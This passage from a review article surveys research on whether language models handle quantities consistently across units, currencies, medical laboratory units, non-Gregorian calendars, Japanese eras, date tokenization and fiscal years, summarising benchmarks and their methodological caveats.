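The check is imperfect because a model may convert correctly when asked to but still make a mistake during another task. Mistral Small 4 copied and multiplied the 330 centimetres correctly and lost track of the unit only in the last line, so it might well have passed a read-back. Some apparent judgment shifts that remain after filtering may therefore be late reading errors. Checking the model's written reasoning, when available, can catch some of these.

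Another approach is to include the necessary conversions in the prompt. *NUMCoT* (2024), an early study of units in word problems, did this in one version of its prompt. If a verdict flips when the units change, but no longer does once the prompt includes "1 mg = 1,000 µg", the model probably had trouble converting.

### Other explanations for a changed answer

Rounding is the easiest problem to prevent. Atta-Duncan used only exact conversions, such as 2 m to 200 cm. Kilometres and miles rarely convert to short numbers, so a tester who starts with round numbers of kilometres ends up comparing them with non-round numbers of miles. Writing half of the questions in miles first spreads the non-round numbers over both units. Keeping values well away from any limit also helps, because rounding near a limit could change the correct verdict.

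The language of the prompt often changes along with the notation. A tester who compares an English question in Western digits with a Hindi question in Devanagari digits can't tell which difference changed the AI's judgment. Testing all four combinations of language and digits isolates the effect of the digits, because the two versions in each language differ only in their digits.

An unfamiliar unit may make a question look like a test. Arsenic isn't normally reported in grains per gallon, so a model given that unit may treat the question as a conversion puzzle without considering whether someone's well water is safe. Testers can avoid this by using only notations that real users write in that setting and testing unusual units separately.

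Models may also have memorised the source question. If a published question and its answer were in the training data, a model can recall the answer to the original but has to work out the restatement. This concern motivated *GSM-Symbolic*, which changed the names and numbers in 100 school maths problems and reported that 25 models did worse on the new versions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-examined 20 of those models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found that only 8 showed a significant change once they allowed for some questions being harder than others. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers, a previously unnoticed difference that accounted for about half of the remaining cases.

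Both findings apply to notation. Testers can control for memorisation by writing new questions and randomly choosing which notation counts as the source. But converting units nearly always changes the size of the numbers, for example from "12" to "0.012". To see whether a model reacts to the unit or to the digits, testers need questions in which small and large numbers appear in both units.

The scoring program can also introduce errors. When Atta-Duncan's problems used scientific notation, the first scoring program marked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correct on 1.7% of them because it accepted answers like "1.494e4" but not "1.494 x 10^4". After Atta-Duncan fixed this, the score was 98.8%. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) makes the same argument about prompt sensitivity in general, reporting that much of the apparent variation across paraphrases disappeared when a language model graded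 the answers instead of a rigid rule. A program that reads "0,012" as 12, or doesn't recognize "१२" as a number, would make a consistent model look inconsistent. Asking for a one-word verdict in every version avoids most of these errors.

### Why invariance is not enough

A model that always gives the same answer passes every control above. Cho and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in about 27% of their tests, where the model's answers satisfied the relation even though its answer to the source question was wrong. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025), a method for training models to answer consistently, therefore reports both accuracy and agreement.

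With arithmetic, the tester can check whether the answers are correct. Atta-Duncan scored consistency and correctness separately, and models that gave the same answer to every version of a problem were almost always right. Without an answer key, the tester has to check instead whether the verdict changes when it should.

Chen, Chen and colleagues made this check in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (August 2026). They asked seven AI judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and then edited the claims. Some edits were irrelevant, such as changing the formatting or the order of clauses, while others mattered, such as deleting "may" from "may improve" or extending a result to a wider population. Three people labelled the edits, and the researchers kept only those that a majority agreed had changed the claim, or left it unchanged, as intended.

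The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the relevant ones. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict on 97.9% of the irrelevant edits but changed it on only 9.3% of the relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of changed verdicts for relevant edits, at 56.1%.

The first figure is partly a result of the study's design. The judges gave graded scores, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of irrelevant edits. This makes the comparison fair, because any judge can detect more changes if it is allowed to change its verdict more often. Most of the seven judges are small, cheap models, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better. The edits changed the content of claims rather than the way quantities were written, so the 31.9% figure doesn't estimate how often a model would detect a changed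 unit.

Averaging the two scores would not help, because a useless judge can still average 50%. Chen and colleagues point out that a judge that never changes its verdict scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one that changes it after every edit scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

The same design works for notation. Each restatement needs a companion question that looks just as similar to the source but contains a different quantity. If the source is 8 µg/L, the restatement is 0.008 mg/L and the companion is 8 mg/L, which is 800 times the US legal limit. A model should give the same verdict for the first two and a different one for the third.

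### What general robustness tests include

Researchers have studied how wording affects models far more than how notation does. De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave seven open models 19 science and maths problems. Without changing the notation, they paraphrased each problem, reordered its facts, lengthened it, shortened it, set it in an academic or a business context, and added a contrast with another scenario. They also repeated the unchanged problem to measure noise. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave effectively the same quality of answer 79.6% of the time, and the larger models were less stable.

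Their measure might have missed one anyway. It compares the overall meaning of a model's solution with that of a reference solution, and counts the answer as stable if the similarity score changes by less than 0.05. Two solutions that differ only in "36.3 metres" and "3630 metres" would probably get very similar scores.

*Brittlebench*, from Meta (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, October 2026 version), is larger and covers stronger models. It adds typos, extra spaces, stray punctuation, irrelevant context and paraphrases to standard test questions. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most harmful change to words or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, both from 2025. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

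They also split the variation in each model's results into a part due to some questions being harder and a part due to the changes to the prompt. The second part was about half of the total for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because they ran each prompt only once, that part also includes the model's ordinary inconsistency, so they treat it as an upper limit on the effect of the prompt changes.

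*Brittlebench* does not change units, currencies, calendars or numerals. Its typo generator leaves equations and mathematical expressions alone to avoid changing the correct answer. *JudgeSense* varies only the instructions, not the text being judged. Atta-Duncan's test changes the notation but requires quantities as answers rather than judgments.

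## Can models recall and compare quantities in any unit or currency?

A model has to know how large a quantity is before it can judge whether a price is fair or a dose is safe. Tests of this step reveal reading errors but provide almost no evidence about whether judgments shift.

Early chatbots were poor at converting units. In 2024, *NUMCoT* tested seven models, all now obsolete, on conversions such as 856 grams to milligrams and on harder ones that involved adding or subtracting quantities first. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, got 48% right in English when it answered directly and 77% when it reasoned step by step. Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, got 44% either way. ChatGPT scored 80% with worked examples in the prompt and 76% when the conversion factors were added, so knowing the factors wasn't the main problem.

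### Stating a known fact in another unit

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, tested something closer to ordinary use. If a model knows a fact in one unit, can it state the same fact in another? This is a test of equivariance, since the number in the answer should change exactly as the unit does. They used three kinds of fact:

- GDP per capita (a country's yearly output divided by its population) for 148 countries in 2021, in each of 112 currencies
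- distances between large cities in Germany, Russia, China, Japan and the United States, in 10 units of length
- food prices in the United States and 76 countries that use kilograms, in 10 units of weight

The seven models, all open and from 2024, were Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and 7B, and Aya Expanse 32B and 8B. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of adjustable values. The prompts were in English and told the model to reply with only a number, so it could not write out a conversion.

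The researchers first let each model choose the unit. For GDP, the models used US dollars 80% of the time and the country's own currency 17% of the time. They always priced food by the pound in the United States and by the kilogram elsewhere. They always gave distances outside the United States in kilometres, but gave distances between US cities in miles 73% of the time and in kilometres otherwise.

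They then specified the unit and measured how far each answer was from the truth, after converting it back to the fact's original unit:

deviation = min(|answer − truth| / truth, 1)

score = 100 × (1 − average deviation)

If two cities are 500 km apart and the model's answer comes to 620 km, the error is 24% and the score is 76. If the answer comes to 1,500 km, the error is 200%, but the cap reduces it to 100%, so the score is 0. The cap keeps a few wild answers from dominating the average. An answer twice the true distance scores 0, the same as one a thousand times too high, while an answer half the true distance scores 50.

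Here are some of the scores:

| Fact | Unit | Llama 3.3 70B | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per capita | US dollar | 71.5 | 62.5 |
| | Euro | 62.5 | 53.1 |
| | Country's own currency | 58.6 | 38.7 |
| | Sudanese pound | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Food prices outside the US | Kilogram | 56.9 | 41.8 |
| | Pound | 29.0 | 25.5 |
| Food prices in the US | Pound | 72.9 | 66.2 |
| | Kilogram | 75.3 | 56.8 |
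| Distances outside the US | Kilometre | 74.9 | 63.8 |
| | Mile | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| | Ken (Japan, 1.8 m) | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Distances in the US | Mile | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| | Kilometre | 91.4 | 77.7 |

Counting US and non-US facts as separate datasets gives five datasets and 35 combinations of model and dataset. The default unit, the one the models had mostly used when not told which to use, gave the best score in 28 of the 35 combinations. Its lead over the second-best unit was statistically significant in 22 of those 28.

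Among switches between metric and imperial units, the largest drop was for food prices. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 57 to 29 when questions about countries that use kilograms asked for the price per pound. But it scored slightly higher on American food prices per kilogram than per pound, and switching from kilometres to miles outside the United States lowered its score by only 4 points. So it can convert between pounds and kilograms in some settings. Perhaps it fails on the price of a pound of maize in Nigerian naira because people rarely write that price down.

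The scoring rule may also exaggerate some differences between units. Suppose a model ignores the unit and always gives the correct price per kilogram. Its answer would be 2.2 times the correct price per pound (0.454 kg), which scores 0, but only 39% below the correct price per peittha (a Burmese unit of 1.63 kg), which scores 61. Llama 3.3 70B did score higher with the peittha (46) than with the pound (29), although its training data surely contained far more prices per pound.

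The worst scores for length and weight mostly come from units that few people would use in such a question. Bui and colleagues class several as obsolete, including the old Turkish mile and the Cape foot of colonial South Africa. The currency results matter more, because people use nearly all of those currencies every day.

The comparison between currencies is also better controlled, because each currency covers the same 148 countries. A low score for the Sudanese pound therefore can't be due to asking about countries with obscure economies. The researchers used whichever of the year's monthly exchange rates was most favourable to the model. On average, the three largest models scored 43 with the currencies of high-income countries, which Bui and colleagues describe as "34% better" than with those of low-income countries. They probably mean 34 points, which would put the low-income score at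 about 9. A relative gap of 34% would put it at about 32, which is hard to reconcile with an average of about 21 across all currencies other than the dollar.

Even when the prompt's language matched the unit, such as a request for Korean won written in Korean, scores for three models were significantly lower than with the default unit in 27 of 30 comparisons. The researchers ran this test because an English prompt might make an unusual currency seem out of place. With Korean prompts, Llama 3.3 70B scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars. With Turkish prompts, it scored 57 points lower in lira.

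The three largest models could recall most of the exchange rates. When they could write out the conversion before answering, their average score in other currencies rose to the level of their direct answers in dollars, though each answer cost more to generate. To answer directly, a model must recall the fact, recall the rate and multiply without writing anything down, and the models seem to have failed at combining these steps.

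The scores are averages for each unit, so they don't reveal how often a model contradicted itself about a particular fact.

### Deciding which of two quantities is larger

A comparison is closer to a judgment, because it produces a verdict that should stay the same in any units, such as whether 110 cm is longer than 1.2 m. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, examined how small open models make such comparisons. They tested five versions of Qwen3, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and two of Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion.

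They measure how close a comparison is with a number they call the *Quantity Margin*. For a first quantity with number r₁ and unit u₁, and a second with r₂ and u₂:

QM = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)

Here s(u) is the size of the unit, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger, and a negative one means that the second is. With unit sizes in metres, the margin for 110 cm and 1.2 m is:

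log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

So 1.2 m is slightly larger. Measuring the units in centimetres instead adds 2 to each of the last two logarithms, so the margin stays at −0.04.

Qwen3-4B-Base chose correctly almost every time when one quantity was between 10 and 100 times the other. Its accuracy fell to about 92% when the larger quantity was about 3.2 to 10 times the smaller, and to between 75% and 79% when it was less than 1.6 times the smaller. Guessing would give 50%. All seven models followed this pattern, and they tended to do worse when one quantity was metric and the other imperial.

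Some cosmetic changes also affected the results. Writing "centimeter" in full tended to give better results than "cm", though not in every setting. Swapping the order of the two quantities changed the model's choice in 6% of cases, and deleting unnecessary zeros, such as the last one in 1.230, changed it in 1.7%.

#### A bag of heuristics

To explain the errors, it helps to group the terms of the formula:

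QM = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s(u₁) − log s(u₂))

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, their values are about +1.96 and −2. A model that calculated both exactly and added them would never make a mistake.

Sasaki and colleagues argue that the models mostly combine rougher cues. They define a *heuristic* as a rule that uses a simple cue and is sometimes wrong, such as "choose the larger number" or "choose the larger unit". A *bag of heuristics* is a set of these weighted rules, and the model chooses whichever quantity gets more total weight.

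In a comparison of 5 km and 3 m, 5 km has both the larger number and the larger unit, so both cues favour it and the model answers correctly. With 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number goes with the smaller unit, so the cues conflict and the answer depends on how heavily the model weights each one. Changing 110 cm to 130 cm reverses the correct answer but leaves both cues the same, because the first number is still larger and its unit is still smaller. A model that used only these two cues would give the same answer for both pairs and get one wrong.

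This kind of conflict is unavoidable in close comparisons between different metric units. If two lengths are almost equal, the one in the smaller unit must have the larger number. The rules therefore conflict exactly where the model most needs precision. (A bag can also contain finer rules, such as "the first number is more than 100 times the second", which is why a model can still get many close comparisons right.)

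The theory implies that a model of this kind should be more reliable on "1.1 m or 1.2 m" than on "110 cm or 1.2 m", and that its verdict may flip between them. Restating 110 cm as 1.1 m removes the conflict, because both lengths are then in metres and the larger number is the right choice. Sasaki and colleagues did not pair questions with their restatements, so they could not measure how often verdicts flip.

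#### Testing the explanation

They tested the theory in two other ways. In the first, they measured how strongly a model leaned towards one answer by comparing the probabilities it gave to "110 cm" and "1.2 m" as replies. They then fitted simple statistical models, called *surrogates*, to predict that leaning from different sets of cues. If a surrogate that uses only two rough cues predicts the leaning well, those cues are a good summary of how the model behaves.

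When Qwen3-4B-Base compared metric lengths, the true margin explained 69% of the variance in the model's leaning across all questions. Two binary cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, explained 82%. For close comparisons, with margins of 0.2 or less, the true margin explained only 2% and the two cues explained 76%.

The 2% figure overstates the contrast. A model that converted the units properly would switch its preference abruptly at a margin of zero, but these surrogates could only fit a straight line to the margin. The researchers also tried small neural networks, which can fit an abrupt switch. With these, the true margin explained 36% of the variance in close comparisons, still less than half of the 74% explained by the differences in number and unit.

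For lengths that mixed metric and imperial units, however, the two yes/no cues predicted close comparisons slightly worse than guessing the average every time, although a much larger set of heuristics explained 64% of the variation. This may be partly because a yard and a metre are nearly the same length, so knowing only which unit is larger helps little.

A cue can predict a model's answers without causing them, so in the second test the researchers changed the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing a question) and checked whether its answer changed as predicted. For the question "110 cm or 1.2 m?", they would replace the part of the activity that seemed to carry the difference in numbers with the same part from another question, such as "500 m or 5 m?", where that difference is +2. They would also replace the part for the difference in units with one from a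 third question, such as "3 km or 3 m?", where it is +3. The two differences now add up to a positive number, so the model should switch to the first answer, 110 cm.

The answer matched the prediction 89% of the time, averaged over three of the model's middle layers. When Sasaki and colleagues instead exchanged parts that seemed to carry the two whole quantities on a common scale, it matched 81% of the time. Exchanging randomly selected parts did no better than chance, which was 50%. So the evidence favours the cues, but 81% is high enough to suggest that the model also holds something like converted quantities. They accept that one model may use both heuristics and exact conversion.

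These results apply to models that answer immediately. The researchers also looked at a few outputs from a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons in writing first. When it had to choose between 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly.

### Units in medical calculations

Some medical unit conversions are harder than converting centimetres to metres. *Creatinine* is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high level can mean they are failing. American laboratories usually report it in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while those in many other countries use micromoles per litre (µmol/L). The first unit measures mass and the second counts molecules, so the conversion factor depends on how heavy the molecule is. According to *An automated data cleaning method for Electronic Health Records*, one millimole per litre is 18 mg/dL for glucose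 but 11.312 mg/dL for creatinine. One mg/dL of creatinine is therefore about 88.4 µmol/L.

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) includes the case of an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. Doctors often estimate how fast the kidneys clear creatinine with the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for men is:

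clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For this patient, that is 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4), or about 25.2 millilitres per minute, which indicates badly impaired kidneys. A version of Qwen3-8B with a calculation tool got this right. A laboratory that uses µmol/L would report the 1.4 as 124. If a model put 124 into the formula without converting it, the clearance would be below 0.3, which would wrongly suggest that the man had almost no kidney function.

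In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) define this type of mistake with a similar example, in which a model treats 134 µmol/L as 134 mg/dL when the correct value is about 1.5 mg/dL. They used a language model to label the errors that other models made on 940 medical calculations. Llama 3.1 8B made 204 unit conversion errors when it reasoned step by step. Having it write code for the arithmetic reduced this only to 181, presumably because the program still runs if the model enters 134 instead of 1.5. Supplying the correct formula reduced the errors to 107, and doing both reduced them to 83. These counts are approximate because the labelling model often disagreed with human experts about the type of error.

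Models also make the opposite mistake. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) tested several small open models on similar calculations. After the researchers corrected the formulas they supplied, the remaining errors in their sample were slips in scoring tables and "invented" conversions of values given to the models. The test questions follow US conventions and do not include laboratory values in mmol/L. No published study appears to give a model the same patient twice, once in each unit, and compare the advice.

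Models can also get units wrong in their own answers. In *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025) sent 726,000 requests for the normal ranges of laboratory tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For 75 of the tests, fewer than 80% of the replies used the same form of the unit. Some of the variation was harmless, such as "liter" and "litre". But one reply gave the normal haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45 *percent*. That is a hundred times too low, because 0.36 to 0.45 is the range expressed as a fraction.

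Real medical records can be just as inconsistent. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD*, which combined records of kidney patients from several countries, reports up to six different units for creatinine. An unlabelled creatinine value is often easy to interpret, since a reading under 20 is unlikely to be in µmol/L. Urea, another marker of kidney function, is harder because its normal ranges in mmol/L (2–7) and mg/dL (6–20) overlap. For this reason, *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability* could not determine which hospitals had used which unit. A model given a urea level of 6.5 with no unit should ask which unit was used.

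### What is known about newer models

Most of the models discussed so far are small or date from 2024 or earlier. The evidence on newer and larger models is more encouraging but less direct.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) tested a large set of open models, including Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3, on imperial and metric versions of the same English school maths problems. The prompt told the models to work step by step. Average accuracy on the two versions differed by no more than one percentage point. This is good evidence against a general penalty for either system. It is weaker evidence that the models understand the units, because a pupil can often solve a problem about miles without knowing how long a mile is. Individual answers could also have changed in both directions without changing the average.

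*Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted a wrong unit conversion in the middle of models' reasoning to test whether they would notice it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected, but in one example GPT-4o mini carried the wrong value through to a final answer of 9,600 seconds. The paper advises caution about these results because many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer.

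*TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent commercial models on spreadsheet data analysis. The models could write and run code. The researchers altered each table in ways that left the correct answer the same, and one of the 12 kinds of alteration converted a column to another unit and relabelled it. Of the questions each model had originally answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 5 got 9% wrong after an alteration, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.5 13%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, got 37% wrong.

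These rates combine all 12 alterations, and adding rows marked as not being data did by far the most damage. Unit conversion was one of a group of changes to how values are written, and that group did slightly more damage overall than reorganising the tables. The rates also include ordinary inconsistency, because Shi and colleagues did not subtract disagreement between repeated runs.

None of these studies includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models at the end of 2026. No one seems to have published a repeat of Bui and colleagues' currency test on any model released since 2024. Writing out the conversion closed most of the gap for the largest models then, so a current model that reasons before it answers would probably do much better. The most likely exceptions are currencies whose exchange rates it doesn't know or whose rates have changed since it was trained.

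## Can models handle the same date in different calendars?

Converting kilometres to miles takes one multiplication, but converting a Hijri date to a Gregorian one requires knowing how long the months are and how the two calendars line up. The main tests of this skill cover only the date itself, not judgments that depend on it, such as whether a contract has expired. They can therefore show whether a model misreads dates, but not whether its judgments change with the calendar.

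### Conversion between six calendars

*SPAN*, a test that Miao and colleagues published in November 2025, covers the Gregorian calendar and five others: Hijri, Persian, Hebrew, Chinese lunisolar and Shaka, a solar calendar from India. Each question goes from the Gregorian calendar to one of the others or back, which makes ten directions. One example gives today's date as 1 July 2060 and asks for the Hijri date ten days ago. The model has to count back to 21 June and then convert that to 22 Muharram 1483.

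A program generates the questions and answers from a Gregorian date. It looks up the same day in the other five calendars, then puts the dates into a question template and a matching piece of code, which it runs to get the correct answer. This works for any date, so testers can use new questions that have never appeared online, where models might learn them. Miao and colleagues used 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060, with 1,780 questions for each date. Some questions ask about a day up to ten days or ten weeks away. Others ask about a festival up to five years away, such as the Gregorian date of Eid al-Fitr in three years' time.

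The six models, from 2024 and early 2025, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. On average they got 34.5% right, and none exceeded 80% on any of the 21 dates. A typical answer was 150 to 300 tokens long, so the models were writing more than just a date. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, got 59%, and GPT-4o reached 95% when it could write code that called a conversion tool.

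Half of the questions ask only for a yes or no, as in "Was the date five days ago 1 Muharram 1380?" The correct answer is always yes, so a model that agreed with everything would get all of them right, and the test can't show whether models would reject a wrong date. The models scored about 19 points higher on these questions than on those that asked for a date. Given the overall average, that works out to roughly 44% and 25%, so the models confirmed correct dates less often than random guessing would.

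All six models did worse on future dates. The rules for converting a date are the same for 2050 as for 1990, so a model that applied them would do equally well on both. The drop suggests that the models partly rely on pairs of equivalent dates from their training text, since few texts give the Hijri date for a day in 2050.

All six also did better when they converted from the Gregorian calendar than towards it, by between 4 and 17 points. Miao and colleagues suspect that this is because most text online starts from Gregorian dates. In practice it puts people who use another calendar at a disadvantage, because someone who writes a Hijri date gives the model the harder direction. (The mix of questions may exaggerate the gap a little. Most models found festival questions easier, and 700 of the 980 festival questions for each test date start from Gregorian festivals such as Christmas. This could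 account for about three points of the gap at most.)

Miao and colleagues report no separate score for the Hijri calendar or any other, and the models they tested are no longer current. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (November 2026) tests models on dates and time zones, but it covers only the Gregorian calendar and leaves the others for future work. Nobody seems to have published cross-calendar scores for the leading models of late 2026.

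### Japanese eras

Japan's calendar has the same months and days as the Gregorian one, so only the year needs converting. It counts years from the start of an era, and a new era begins when a new emperor takes the throne. Heisei 31 ended on 30 April 2019 and Reiwa 1 began the next day, so 2019 corresponds to both.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, gave eleven models three tasks involving Japanese eras. Five of the models were small ones built for Japanese, four were small ones built mainly for English, and the other two were GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. The first task was to convert years between the Japanese and Gregorian calendars. The Japanese models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did this almost perfectly, while some of the English models failed even at this task.

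The second task was to add ten years to a date, always across the end of an era. For example, ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27 is 19 September, Reiwa 7. Four years after Heisei 27 is Heisei 31, which is also Reiwa 1, and six years after that is Reiwa 7. A model that treats Reiwa 1 as the year after Heisei 31 gets Reiwa 6, and the English models often made this kind of one-year mistake. Several models just added ten to the year number and gave answers like "Heisei 37", which would have been 2025 if the era had not ended in 2019.

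The best Japanese model, llm-jp-3-13b, got 99% right across the change from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% across the previous era change, in 1989. All nine small models did badly on the changes of 1912 and 1926, and DeepSeek V3 struggled with them too. The training text of llm-jp-3-13b is public, and the model's accuracy closely followed how often years of the later era appear in that text, with a correlation of 0.996 based on only four era changes.

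The third task was to recall the birth years of 1,200 Japanese people. Every model did better in Gregorian years than in era years. Some replied with a Gregorian year even after three examples that used era years.

Sasaki and colleagues also checked how often a model that gave the right era year for a person also gave the right Gregorian year. Some Japanese models did so more than 80% of the time, and others only about half the time, although these models convert years almost perfectly when asked. A model could therefore state a fact in one notation and be able to convert it, yet still fail to state it in the other, much as with GDP figures in foreign currencies.

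### How models reassemble a split date

Tokenizers often cut dates in places that have nothing to do with the calendar. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure this with a score they call the *date fragmentation ratio*. It compares a model's tokens with an ideal split into year, month and day:

F = 0.10·S + 0.10·D + 0.05·(N − N₀) + 0.30·θ

S is 1 if the tokenizer cuts through a year, month or day, and 0 if it doesn't. D is 1 if separators such as slashes get lost. N − N₀ is the number of tokens beyond the ideal. The last term measures how much the two lists of pieces differ:

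θ = 1 − (t · b) / (|t| |b|)

Here t and b count how often each piece occurs in the model's split and in the ideal split, respectively. θ is 0 if the counts match and 1 if the splits have no pieces in common.

For example, 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, would ideally be split into 10, 27 and 1606, but Llama 3's tokenizer produces 102, 716 and 06. It cuts through parts of the date, which adds 0.10 to the score. The date has no separators to lose and both splits have three tokens, so the next two terms are zero. The two splits have no tokens in common, which adds 0.30, for a total of 0.40.

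Higher fragmentation went with lower accuracy on questions such as which team a footballer played for on a given date, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, got 71% right with slashes between the day, month and year, and 61% with no separators. The correct answers were the same in both formats, so this is a failure of invariance within a single calendar. All the models did much better at recognising that 20251403 and 14 March 2025 are the same date, scoring between 88% and 97%.

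Bhatia and colleagues examined where in four Qwen2.5 models a date is recognised. A language model processes text in a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier, known as a *linear probe*, to tell from the model's internal activity whether two differently written dates were the same. For dates between 1600 and 2010, the probe reached 80% accuracy a seventh of the way through the largest model (7 billion parameters), but not until halfway through the smallest (0.5 billion).

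That pattern did not hold for dates between 2010 and 2025. The largest model needed about 60% of its layers to reach that point, and the smallest never reached it. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to tokenizers splitting the "20" in these years unevenly.

They also tried to trace the order in which a model uses the pieces of a date. When Llama 3 judged whether 03122025 is a valid date, it appeared to draw on "25", then "220", then "031", an order no person would use. They did not validate the tracing method, so this result is only suggestive.

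### Hijri and lunar dates in five languages

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Bhatia, Isa and colleagues extended the work to more languages and calendars. Their test, MultiTempBench, starts from 750 English questions about date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. They translated these into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, a West African language, and wrote the dates in four ways for each language, for a total of 15,000 items. The fourth way uses Hijri dates in Arabic and Hausa and lunar dates in Chinese, but only a longer Gregorian phrase in English and German.

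Only 2,250 of the items therefore involve another calendar. The published scores average over all four ways of writing the date, so they show how models do in Arabic overall but not with Hijri dates specifically. The paper's appendix also describes the Hausa items as combining an Islamic month with a Gregorian year, which can be ambiguous. For example, "Ramadan 2030" could refer to two different months, because Ramadan begins twice that year.

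GPT-4o got 71% right in Arabic, 54% in English and 52% in Hausa. Phi-4 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, fell from 66% in English to 29% in Hausa. The models answered without worked examples or prompts to reason, which may have lowered some of their scores. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 20%, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored less than half as high as the 4-billion-parameter version.

The researchers then compared two possible explanations for the differences between models. One was fragmentation, which they measured with the same four terms as the earlier formula. They changed the weights to 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 after five students had rated how badly 100 dates were broken up.

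The other was whether a model keeps dates in order internally. For each year from 1990 to 2024, they took the list of numbers h that represents it inside the model and fitted a linear formula to recover the year:

year ≈ W·h + b

R² measures the formula's success as the share of the variation in years that it captures. A value near 1 means the years lie in order along a straight line, like marks on a ruler. Adding ten years could then mean moving a fixed distance along that line.

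The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy across models. The fragmentation column is for date arithmetic. The linear-order column is for all three tasks together, and its measure combines years with months, days and separators. (Taken separately, years generally had the strongest correlation, especially in English and Chinese.)

| Language | Web text available | Fragmentation | Linear order |
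|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300 GB | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| German | 66 GB | weak | 0.44 |
| Chinese | 47 GB | weak | 0.75 |
| Arabic | 28 GB | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | 0.3 GB | −0.97 | 0.10 |

Every tokenizer in the paper breaks up Gregorian dates less badly in Hausa than in English, as measured by average fragmentation ratio. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that models learn to reassemble the fragments of English dates because these are so common in training, but that Hausa dates are too rare for models to do the same with them. Once a model can recover the parts of a date, its accuracy depends more on how it uses them, and it seems to help if the model represents years in order along a line.

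This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A model whose tokenizer handles Hausa badly probably also saw little Hausa in training, which would lower its score anyway. Models that share a tokenizer also share a fragmentation ratio, so there are fewer independent data points than models. The correlation was also weaker on the other tasks, at −0.74 for time zones and −0.58 for the order of events in Hausa. The researchers call the low-resource part of the result suggestive because that group has only two languages. Arabic fits the group poorly, since it has more than half as much web text as Chinese and about 90 times as much as Hausa.

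In Arabic, tokenizers don't consistently fragment Hijri dates more than Gregorian ones. The average fragmentation ratio with GPT-4's tokenizer is 0.14 for Hijri dates and 0.19 for Gregorian dates, while Llama 3's gives 0.36 and 0.35. GPT-4's tokenizer does fragment Chinese lunar dates more than Gregorian ones, with ratios of 0.41 and 0.12. The test for linear order used only Gregorian dates, so it doesn't show how models store Hijri ones.

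### Fiscal years

Models also make mistakes with companies' fiscal years. In *FinRetrieval*, Kim and Huang (2026) gave AI agents (models that can use tools) 500 questions about company figures and access to a financial database. Claude Opus 4.5 found the right figure for 93.4% of questions about companies on US exchanges and 87.8% of questions about other companies, a gap of 5.6 percentage points. The gap was 4.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.6 for GPT-5.2.

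The gap disappeared among companies whose fiscal year ends in December, with accuracy of 95.8% for non-US companies and 95.6% for US ones. Accuracy was only 65% for fiscal years ending in March and 79% for those ending in September, though these figures come from just 17 and 42 questions.

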